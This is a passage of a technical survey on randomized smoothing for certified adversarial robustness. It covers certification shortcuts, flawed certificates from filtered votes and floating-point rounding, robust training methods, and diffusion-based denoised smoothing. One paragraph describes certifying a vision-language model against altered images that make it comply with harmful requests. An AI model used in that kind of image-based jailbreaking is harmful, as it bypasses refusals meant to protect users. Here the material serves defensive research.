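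Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, calculated how much the radius shrinks when fewer samples are used. If most pictures have a pA of at least 0.7, the average radius from n noisy copies is roughly 1 − 1.64z/√n times the radius from unlimited sampling. For α = 0.001, z is 3.29, and the formula predicts 46% of the full radius for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The certificate does not depend on this formula, so an error in it cannot make a certificate false.

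Seferis and colleagues tested this on LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes a picture and a text prompt and writes an answer. Attackers can alter the picture to make such a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers added noise to copies of the picture, kept the prompt fixed, and had a second language model label each answer harmful or harmless. The average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000, on four graphics cards.

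The smoothing theorem applies unchanged to the two models taken together, so it can certify a radius within which the second model's majority label stays the same. Seferis and colleagues argue that the same radius holds for the true majority label, provided that the second model is wrong less than half the time. Their proof assumes that it mislabels harmful answers as harmless exactly as often as the reverse. Without that assumption, the claim can fail. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and the second model labels all of these correctly but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 56% of the answers harmless, and with enough samples the system gets a certificate for "harmless" even though most of its answers are harmful. A smaller problem is that their pseudocode chooses the majority label and counts it on the same batch, which with two labels can double the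 failure probability unless one halves α.

Other methods, such as *RRISE* (2026), train a second network to predict the vote counts or the radius. A prediction becomes a certificate only if its error is also bounded. Lin and colleagues list one method that predicts vote counts in 6.2 seconds per ImageNet image, but note that it lacks a formal guarantee.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues' method runs the network once on the clean picture instead of on noisy copies, and uses derivatives to make a linear approximation of how noise changes the features. It combines this with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights to get an approximate Gaussian distribution over the class scores. A formula called the Laplace bridge turns this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The method then draws 100,000 samples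 from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often class A has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet picture instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, the time for one CIFAR-10 picture fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. Lin and colleagues say the method keeps smoothing's formal guarantees, but their argument does not establish this. The samples come from the Dirichlet distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound limits only the error in estimating that distribution's probabilities. It does not limit the difference between those probabilities and the network's real votes, however many samples one draws.

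The paper proves a bound on one part of that difference, the error from replacing the Gaussian scores with a Dirichlet distribution. The bound assumes that the scores vary little, contains an unspecified constant, and does not cover the straight-line approximation. That approximation is plausible for short noise vectors, but a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28. The method does not reduce the radius to allow for these errors.

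The paper's results suggest that the errors are very large. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires class A to win at least 84% of the noisy votes. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained without noise, Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 81.1% of pictures at this radius, while ordinary sampling certified 0.8%. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because with 100,000 votes it is less than half a percentage point near 84%. If both results come from the same network, class A falls short of 84% for nearly all of the pictures that the fast method certified. The 81.1% should therefore not be compared with certified accuracies from CERTIFY.

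### Counting only the votes that pass a filter

A certificate can also be false when the votes are real but the procedure counts only some of them. For example, a system might discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and compute the radius from the winner's share of the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a simple example in which the resulting certificate is false.

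The input is a single number u, and σ = 1. The base classifier gives class 1 a probability of 9ᵘ/(1 + 9ᵘ). The filter keeps a noisy copy only if one of the two classes has a probability above 0.9, which happens when u is below −1 (label 0) or above 1 (label 1).

For an input of −0.1, a noisy copy falls below −1 with probability 18.4% and above 1 with probability 13.6%, so the filter keeps 32.0% of the copies. Class 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. But the two regions are symmetric about zero, so class 1 wins for any input above zero. The prediction is therefore different at 0.01, which is only 0.11 from the original input and within that radius.

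The smoothing theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the input moves. It applies to the probability that a noisy copy survives and gets label 0. It doesn't directly apply to the share of survivors that get label 0, because the denominator of that ratio, the number of survivors, also changes with the input.

The repair is to use the joint probabilities of surviving and getting each label, 18.4% and 13.6%, in the two-class-probability version of the formula:

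R = ½(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1.

This is exactly the distance to the point where the answer changes. The winning probability is below one half, but the formula only requires it to be higher than every other label's. The repair leaves the filtered classifier's answers unchanged, because dividing both probabilities by the same number of survivors does not change which is larger. It also requires no extra runs of the network, only keeping the discarded copies in the total and splitting α among the bounds for the winner and its rivals.

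Khilji and colleagues show that the original shortcut is safe if the set of copies that the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The filter in the example breaks this condition because it keeps two separate regions. For filters in general, Khilji and colleagues prove that no share of the surviving votes below 100% guarantees any positive radius.

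The mistake also occurs in practice. Khilji and colleagues examined a published CIFAR-10 classifier from AuditVotes, a 2026 method that keeps only the noisy copies on which the network's confidence is above 0.9. At radius 0.5, the shortcut gave 60.1% certified accuracy, but the joint probabilities supported only 32.0%. Smoothing without the filter certified 39.2%, so the filter's apparent benefit at this radius came from the invalid formula. The researchers then searched for label changes around 128 pictures chosen without looking at the model's answers, and used fresh samples to confirm changes inside the claimed radius for 12 of them. This is enough to refute the method's certificates, though the search may have missed other false ones.

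### When the computer rounds

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each calculation. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that rounding can push a computed radius slightly above the true one. They searched just inside the computed radius for inputs that change the classifier's answer. For random linear classifiers, whose certificates should be exact, they succeeded about half the time. When they also allowed for rounding in the length of the perturbation, they succeeded about 5% of the time.

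Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because the error depends on the data and grows with the number of calculations. Jin and colleagues note that they could construct a linear classifier that fails even after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, and reporting the lower end of the radius's range. This reduced their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers to zero.

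Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing on handwritten digits, but the evidence for this result is much weaker. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce it and suggest two reasons. The attack seems to have used a simple majority vote to decide whether the answer had changed, and near the edge of the certified radius the vote can be so close that the majority depends on chance. The attack also tried many candidates for each picture, which made a chance success more likely.

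Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds off some of the final digits, and the possible results depend on the original value. A base classifier can therefore test whether a noisy value could have come from a particular original value a by subtracting a, adding it back, and checking whether the result is the same.

They built a classifier that performs only this check, with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. Practically every noisy copy of a passes, so the vote is unanimous and the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9. Only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 pass, so the smoothed classifier gives 0 the other label, even though 0 is only 0.82 from a, well within the certified radius.

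The effect is far stronger for whole pictures, because the classifier can check every value. The theorem relies on the noise distributions around two nearby pictures overlapping. After rounding, the distributions around two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by at most two intensity levels per value can have almost no points in common. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that gets 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test pictures, even though every one of those pictures has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside a normal network to pass a certification test on known pictures.

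Digital images have only 256 levels per value, so their repair rounds each noisy copy to the same grid of levels before passing it to the network. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, and the theorem holds for any base classifier. The procedure draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to very high precision, instead of adding noise and then rounding. With this change, the one-number example gets a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

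With the same 100,000 noise vectors for every picture, the repair raises the time per CIFAR-10 picture from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Each certificate's probability of failure is still at most 0.1%, and the limit on the expected number of false certificates is also unchanged. But failures on different pictures are no longer independent, so the correction from 49% to 48% above would not apply. Drawing new noise for each picture keeps the failures independent but takes 31.7 seconds per picture.

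For ordinary networks, the repair barely changes the results. With σ = 0.25, one CIFAR-10 classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2% before the repair and 60.0% after. Voráček and Hein found no substantial differences in any network they tested, so rounding probably hasn't inflated published accuracies much. The danger is greater when whoever supplies the classifier has a reason to cheat.

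## Training and fine-tuning a classifier to withstand noise

Cohen and colleagues explain why a network trained only on clean pictures does badly on noisy ones. In high dimensions, a Gaussian cloud has almost none of its mass near its centre. With σ = 0.5, nearly every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies at a Euclidean distance of about 28 from the original, so clean and noisy pictures occupy practically separate regions of the input space. Training on clean pictures alone does not teach the network the right answers in the noisy region.

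The simplest remedy is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh noise to each training picture. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. Ordinary training minimises −log F_y(x), which is close to zero when that probability is close to 1. Gaussian augmentation instead minimises

E[−log F_y(x + δ)], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

E means the average over the noise, and σ is normally the noise level that the smoothed classifier will use later.

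A larger σ allows certification at larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) tested networks trained this way on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 76.6% and certified accuracy was 42.2% at radius 0.5, but no image could be certified at radius 1.0 because the largest certifiable radius, 3.81σ, was 0.95. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 47.2%, but certified accuracy was 21.6% at radius 1.0 and 10.0% at radius 2.0.

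*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that more noise can also shrink the radius, because it pushes copies out of the region that the base classifier assigns to the right class. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the base classifier returns "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" everywhere else. With 100,000 noisy copies of the input 0, the certified radius is about 0.4 for σ = 0.1, 0.9 for σ = 0.25, 0.8 for σ = 0.5 and 0.5 for σ = 1. With σ = 1.5, most copies land outside the interval and the smoothed classifier returns "dog".

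### SmoothAdv: attacking the smoothed classifier

Gaussian augmentation trains the network on noise around the original picture only. SmoothAdv, the training method of Salman and colleagues, also trains it on noise around adversarial examples. It looks for the picture x′ within a distance ε of x that maximises

−log E[F_y(x′ + δ)].

The attack maximises −log E[F_y(x′ + δ)], the loss of the averaged prediction, so it targets the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising E[−log F_y(x′ + δ)], the average loss of the individual predictions, and found such attacks ineffective. Taking the logarithm before averaging can change which perturbation an attacker chooses. Suppose one perturbation gives two noisy copies correct-label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and a second gives both copies 0.4. With two classes, the second fools the network on both copies, and it also gives the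 lower average probability, 0.40 against 0.455. But the average of the individual losses is 2.4 for the first and only 0.9 for the second, so an attacker maximising that average would choose the first, weaker perturbation.

For each training picture, SmoothAdv draws between one and eight noise vectors, takes a few gradient steps towards the worst x′, adds the same noise vectors to x′, and trains the network to label the results correctly. This training only raises pA and provides no guarantee by itself. Adversarial training of the base classifier alone gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

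With the best σ for each radius, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Pretraining on ImageNet and using extra unlabelled images raised accuracy at radius 0.5 further, to 63%.

### MACER: maximising the radius

Each attack step requires another pass through the network, which makes SmoothAdv slow. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, avoided attacks by putting the certified radius into the loss. Their method averages the network's probabilities over 16 noisy copies. If z_y is the average for the correct label and z_B the highest average for any other label, the loss is

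−log z_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(z_y) − Φ⁻¹(z_B).

The second term applies only to pictures that the averaged prediction gets right, and λ sets its weight. The quantity (σ/2)ξ is the radius formula from the smoothing theorem, with average probabilities in place of vote shares. Training can't use vote shares because a small change to the network's weights usually changes no votes, so there is no gradient to follow.

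The limit γ stops the method from enlarging a radius that is already large. Without it, training would be unstable, because Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues used γ = 8, which corresponds to a radius of 4σ, just above the largest radius CERTIFY can return. Training for σ = 0.25 took 62 hours on CIFAR-10 and 118 on ImageNet, while SmoothAdv took 83 and 193 hours.

### Consistency regularization

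Jeong and Shin used a simpler penalty. They kept Gaussian augmentation and added a term that grows when the network gives different predictions for different noisy copies of the same picture:

E[−log F_y(x + δ)] + λ · (E[KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + δ))] + H(F̂(x))).

Here F(x + δ) is the network's list of label probabilities for one noisy copy, and F̂(x) is the average of these lists over all copies. The KL divergence measures how far each copy's prediction is from the average. H is the entropy, which is high when the average is spread over many labels. Without the entropy term, the network can make its predictions agree by giving every label almost the same probability.

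Two noisy copies per picture are enough, so training takes only about twice as long as plain Gaussian augmentation. But the penalty does not depend on the correct label. When Jeong and Shin set λ to 40 on handwritten digits, training often produced classifiers that had the largest possible radius on every input but were no more accurate than chance.

The table gives Jeong and Shin's results for all four methods on CIFAR-10, with the same network design and σ = 0.5. SmoothAdv uses its best published settings, and consistency regularization uses λ = 20.

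| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Average certified radius | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 | 4.6 hours |
| SmoothAdv | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 | 23.1 hours |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 0.691 | 14.1 hours |
| Consistency regularization | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 | 8.7 hours |

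Later methods have surpassed these figures. At radius 1.0, each of the three specialized methods certifies over 50% more images than Gaussian augmentation. All three lose some clean accuracy, and SmoothAdv loses the most.

At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues reported a larger average certified radius for MACER (0.556) than for SmoothAdv (0.538). Jeong and Shin found that MACER's figure came from a test on only 500 images. On the full test set, they measured a larger radius for SmoothAdv (0.544) than for MACER (0.531).

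### Adapters for pretrained networks

All these methods train a whole network for each noise level, which is expensive for large models. One alternative is to fine-tune an existing classifier on denoised pictures, which the next section covers, and a later section describes fine-tuning an encoder so that each class forms a Gaussian cluster. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, instead froze a pretrained feature extractor and trained a small module beside it. The combined classifier is

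F(x) = head(extractor(x) + adapter(x)).

The feature extractor and the adapter both receive the noisy image, and the adapter learns a correction to the extractor's features. Training uses ordinary Gaussian augmentation and updates only the adapter and the head, which is a final linear layer. The smoothing theorem applies unchanged to the combined classifier.

For vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, the adapter is a low-rank correction to the weight matrices. The method adds the product of a 768 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 768 matrix to a 768 by 768 weight matrix, so it trains about 6,000 entries instead of about 590,000. In a network of 304 million parameters, the adapter adds about 0.4 million. For ResNet-110, the network in the table above, the adapter consists of the convolutional layers of ResNet-18, which have about 11 million parameters, several times as many as the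 CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-110.

The method requires access to the network's internal features, whereas smoothing requires only its predictions. It does not reduce the computation needed for certification, and it needs a separate adapter for each noise level. Deng and colleagues combined three adapters to cover three noise levels at once, but this lowered accuracy on noisy ImageNet pictures by two to five percentage points.

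On ImageNet, the large transformer with an adapter certified 65.1% of images at radius 1.0 and 23.9% at radius 3.0. Ordinary smoothing with a network of the same size certified 51.8% and 17.0%, and a competing model pretrained to remove noise certified 64.6% and 27.5%. The adapter is therefore competitive with far less training.

The CIFAR-10 results are much harder to believe. Deng and colleagues report 92.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 with a transformer, while the best rival in that comparison reached 37.7%, and they do not explain the gap. Image size might account for it. Such transformers usually take images 224 pixels wide, and enlarging a CIFAR-10 image sevenfold multiplies the L2 norm of any perturbation by seven, so a radius of 1.0 on the enlarged image would be only 0.14 on the original. Enlargement would not explain the 65.1% they report with ResNet-110, which takes images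 at their original size. These figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

The average certified radius in the table is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting wrong answers as zero. Zhai and colleagues used it to rank classifiers by a single number, because one classifier often does better at small radii and another at large ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should abandon it because a few very easy images can dominate the average.

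Suppose two classifiers with σ = 0.5 face ten test pictures, and CERTIFY uses 100,000 noisy copies:

| | Pictures labelled correctly | Share of correct votes on those pictures | Radius of each | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 10 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Classifier Q | 3 | 100% | 1.91 | 0.57 |

Q has the larger average even though it gets seven of the ten pictures wrong. At radius 0.4, P has a certified accuracy of 100% and Q only 30%.

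This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. That adds as much to the average radius as correcting a misclassified picture by raising its pA from 0 to 0.76.

The ranking can also depend on the number of noisy copies. Sun and colleagues compare a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every picture correctly with a useless one that always returns the same class, on a test set split evenly between two classes. With σ = 1, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius at 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the lower one at 100 (0.750 against 0.756) and the higher one again at 200 (0.913 against 0.909). At the usual 100,000 copies, its average is 1.91 against 1.26.

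Sun and colleagues also found that the special training methods do better than Gaussian augmentation at large radii but classify fewer pictures correctly. To test whether a focus on easy pictures could explain the rising averages, they designed a training method that deliberately favors them. It discards pictures that are hard for the network, shows the easy ones more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, this raised the average certified radius to 0.844, above the previous best of 0.815. Clean accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 51.5% for Gaussian augmentation.

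This is strong evidence that the average certified radius can rise while accuracy on hard pictures falls. The same method still raised certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 2.3% to 16.1%, a real gain for someone who needs protection at that distance. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it doesn't show where on the curve a gain occurred.

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If the number of copies and α are fixed, researchers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each radius. If these settings may vary, researchers should report the distribution of pA across the test set, measured with many copies. A classifier is better under every setting if, for each value p from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of pictures with pA of at least p. Often neither of two classifiers will pass this test, and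 the choice then depends on which radii matter.

### Why σ cannot simply vary from picture to picture

The noise level that gives the largest radius differs widely between pictures, but choosing σ separately for each one can invalidate the certificate. The smoothing theorem requires the votes at x and x + δ to be taken under the same σ. If the system chooses a different σ for the altered picture, the certificate no longer applies to the classifier in use.

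This can fail in the interval example. With σ = 0.5, the input 0 gets the label "cat" and a certified radius of about 0.8. If the system then chooses σ = 1.5 for the input 0.1, slightly less than half the noisy copies fall between −1 and 1, so it gets the label "dog". *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a similar counterexample to a method that optimises σ for each input.

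Letting σ change only slowly across the input space does not help much. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the length of a noise vector is rarely more than 1 away from 27.7. With σ = 0.55, it is about 30.5. A base classifier could therefore tell the two noise levels apart by length alone and answer differently for each. A proof that must hold for every base classifier has to cover this one, so it works only if σ changes very little.

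Another approach stores the certified ball around each input and gives the same label to any later input that falls inside it. The system's answers then depend on which inputs it has already seen, and it cannot process inputs in parallel.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing

In December 2025, Sun, Mao and Vechev showed in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that σ can vary between inputs as long as it is constant around the input being certified, x. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and ordinary smoothing with that σ certifies the label within R_c, then the predicted label cannot change within the smaller of the two distances. Inside that ball the system behaves like an ordinary smoothed classifier with a single noise level, so the original theorem applies. The researchers also checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

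The remaining difficulty is to prove that σ is locally constant, and smoothing can do this too. Dual Randomized Smoothing treats the choice of σ as a classification problem with a few possible answers, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0:

1. A smoothed classifier with its own fixed noise level chooses σ for the picture, and CERTIFY gives the radius R_σ within which that choice cannot change.
2. Another classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, labels the picture, and CERTIFY gives the radius R_c.
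3. The system returns the label and the smaller radius.

If the choice of σ is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.8 and the label within 1.1, the final certified radius is 0.8. Each step may fail with probability at most α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α. With 10,000 noisy copies, using α/2 instead of α lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

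To train the network that chooses σ, Sun and colleagues estimate the certified radius R of each training picture at every allowed noise level, using only 100 noisy copies. They then give each level a target probability proportional to e^R. If the radii at three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level's target is 71%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, its target is only 36%, because choosing another level would do little harm. A consistency penalty makes the choice stable under noise, which enlarges R_σ.

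The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the classifiers first remove noise with a diffusion model. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, selects the largest noise level that can certify an image.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
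| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, each about six percentage points. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their dual method at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even though they fine-tuned the classifier in their own method and not the ones with fixed noise. The dual method's advantage is that a single system also certifies some images at radius 2.0, which a fixed σ of 0.5 cannot do.

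The pattern was the same on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, the dual method certified 60.6% of images, compared with 55.8% for Multiscale and 64.4% for a fixed σ of 0.5. At radius 1.0, it certified 48.0%, compared with 41.0% for Multiscale and 52.4% for the fixed σ. Multiscale did better at radius 2.0, certifying 25.2% to the dual method's 17.0%.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.6 seconds with the dual method and 14.1 with ordinary smoothing. Multiscale took 20.2 seconds on average, but up to 42.2 for pictures that needed all three noise levels. If only a single radius matters, choosing one suitable σ still works better and takes less computation.

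## Removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying

The methods in the previous section train a classifier to cope with noisy pictures. Denoised smoothing instead leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each noisy picture before classifying it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) proposed this partly for people who cannot retrain a classifier, such as customers of a commercial image-recognition service who can only send in pictures and read the answers.

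A denoiser D takes a noisy picture and returns an estimate of the clean one. If h is an ordinary classifier trained on clean pictures, the base classifier consists of both networks:

f(x + δ) = h(D(x + δ)), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including the pair, so CERTIFY works without changes. The certificate covers the smoothed version of the pair, and h on its own is still as easy to fool as before.

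The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The picture-cleaning defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had to remove the attacker's perturbation, but here the smoothing theorem guarantees that no perturbation within the certified radius changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser D for each noise level and tried two losses. The mean squared error, E‖D(x + δ) − x‖², trains D to recover accurate pixel values. The stability loss is −log of the probability that the classifier h, given the denoised picture, assigns to the label it gave the clean picture. This loss trains D to preserve the information h uses to recognise the picture, and it gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training with it requires the gradients of h, which a commercial service does not reveal, so for such services Salman and colleagues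 used other classifiers in place of h.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 without a denoiser certified 4% of pictures at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or to 31% with stand-ins. But a ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures certified 52%, so a better denoiser could still have improved the result considerably.

### One step of a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that can generate new pictures resembling its training data. Training takes a clean picture x, chooses a timestep t at random, and mixes in standard Gaussian noise ε:

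x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

The number α_t falls from about 1 at the first timestep to about 0 at the last, so x_t ranges from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network learns to predict ε from x_t and t. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used such a network as a ready-made denoiser. The only obstacle was a difference in scale. Smoothing adds noise to the picture at full strength, whereas diffusion training also shrinks the picture. Multiplying x + δ by √α_t shrinks the picture correctly and leaves noise with standard deviation σ√α_t. For this to equal √(1 − α_t), the timestep must satisfy

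σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

The method then has five steps:

1. Find the timestep t that satisfies this formula.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the picture and multiply the result by √α_t to get x_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once to predict the noise, ε̂, and compute the clean estimate x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂)/√α_t.
4. Classify x̂ with an ordinary classifier and count the label as one vote.
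5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise, and let CERTIFY convert the votes into a radius.

These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so a noise level of 0.5 becomes 1.0 in the formula. This gives α_t = 0.5, the timestep at which picture and noise have equal weight. Suppose a pixel's clean value is 0.2 and the noise adds 0.8, making 1.0. Step 2 multiplies this by 0.71. If the model predicts noise of 0.7 instead of 0.8, step 3 gives (0.71 − 0.71 × 0.7)/0.71 = 0.3, much closer to the clean value than the noisy 1.0 was.

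Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a classifier with 305 million, without training either further. They certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. In 2022, that certified accuracy was 14 percentage points above the previous best by any method. Kyungmin Lee had made a first attempt with a diffusion-type model in 2021 but reached only 41%.

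The new method lost its advantage at large radii. It was slightly behind the best earlier method at radii of 1.5 and 2.0, and at 3.0 it certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

Some of the gain also came from the classifier, which was trained on far more images than those in competing methods. On CIFAR-10, a large classifier pretrained on an expanded version of ImageNet reached 63.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With the same denoiser, a network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%, less than several methods that used no denoiser.

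### Why one step, and why a diffusion model

A diffusion model normally removes noise over many steps, which produces sharper pictures than an estimate made in one step. But Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers classified the one-step estimates correctly more often. The sharp details in the many-step pictures were frequently wrong, and some pictures showed a different object from the original.

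The one-step estimate is blurry because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and the prediction that minimises squared error is their average. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *DiffSmooth* that the one-step estimate is close to this average when the model's training loss is small. The usual many-step process adds fresh noise at every step and produces one of the possible pictures at random.

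The main problem seems to be the randomness rather than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a many-step procedure that adds no fresh noise. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised a standard network's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, though it ran the diffusion model 35 times per picture. The large pretrained classifier's accuracy rose only from 50.8% to 54.0%.

A diffusion model used for a single step is an ordinary denoiser, so something else must explain its advantage over the purpose-built denoisers of 2020. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured how often a fixed classifier recognised the denoised pictures. At σ = 0.5, the classifier's accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range used for generating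 pictures. Training on other noise levels therefore helps even when the model is used at only one.

### A bad denoiser cannot make a certificate false

A poor denoiser lowers certified accuracy, but it never makes a certificate false, because the theorem assumes nothing about how well the denoiser works.

If a denoiser turned every image into the same grey square, the classifier would give every image the same label, and its certificates would be valid but useless. More commonly, a poor denoiser cleans some noisy copies of an image well and others badly, which splits the vote and shrinks the certified radius.

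This makes denoised smoothing unusually safe for a method that depends on a learned model of the data. Every certificate still holds even if the model was trained badly or on the wrong images, apart from the sampling and rounding errors covered earlier.

The guarantee requires the denoiser to use only the noisy copy. If it also used the original input, which an attacker may have altered, the theorem would no longer cover the whole system. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, wanted the denoising to adapt to the input, so they needed a different proof. They treat a guided diffusion model as a long sequence of differentially private steps and limit the total information these steps can reveal about the input. This total determines the certificate. They report that one way of guiding the model improves both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

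### DensePure: many reverse runs and a vote

The many-step process ends at a random picture, so *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) runs it 40 times on each noisy copy, using different random seeds and shortening each run to 10 steps. It then classifies the 40 results and takes the most common label, which counts as a single vote in CERTIFY. This makes the base classifier's answers partly random, which the theorem allows.

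Xiao and colleagues showed that an ideal diffusion model, starting from a noisy picture z, ends at the clean picture x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)),

where p is the density of the data. The likeliest results are therefore common kinds of picture that lie close to z. If pictures with the right label dominate that region, most runs will end at one of them.

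Suppose denoising a noisy copy of a cat image produces a cat in 60% of runs and a dog in the rest. A majority vote over 40 runs then gives the right label about 87% of the time. If every noisy copy behaved like this, voting would increase the certified radius from 0.25σ to 1.1σ. If only 40% of runs produced a cat, voting would make the right label less likely.

The experiments fit this explanation. Taking more steps per run raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without the vote, since a sharper image doesn't help if it shows the wrong object.

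On ImageNet, DensePure reached a certified accuracy of 77.8% at radius 0.5 and 42.2% at radius 2.0. One-step denoising reached 74.0% and 31.0% when Xiao and colleagues reran it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, they report 64.6% for DensePure and 56.2% for one-step denoising. But Carlini and colleagues had published 63.0% for the one-step method with the same kind of classifier, so the gain on CIFAR-10 may be small.

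DensePure takes a lot of computing time because it runs the diffusion model 400 times per noisy copy, or four million times for a picture with 10,000 copies. Zhang and colleagues found that denoising 10,000 copies of an ImageNet picture once each took 553 seconds. At that speed, DensePure would need about 61 hours per picture. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a faster setting of 10 runs with two steps each, which would still take about three hours.

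### DiffSmooth: one denoising step and many classifications

Zhang and colleagues noticed that classifying the 10,000 denoised copies took a ResNet-50 only 11 seconds, so their method, DiffSmooth, repeats this step. It denoises each noisy copy once, makes several versions of the result by adding a different small noise vector to each, classifies them all, and averages the label probabilities. The label with the highest average counts as one vote. With ten noise vectors, classification would take about 110 seconds instead of 11, and the total time would rise by less than a fifth.

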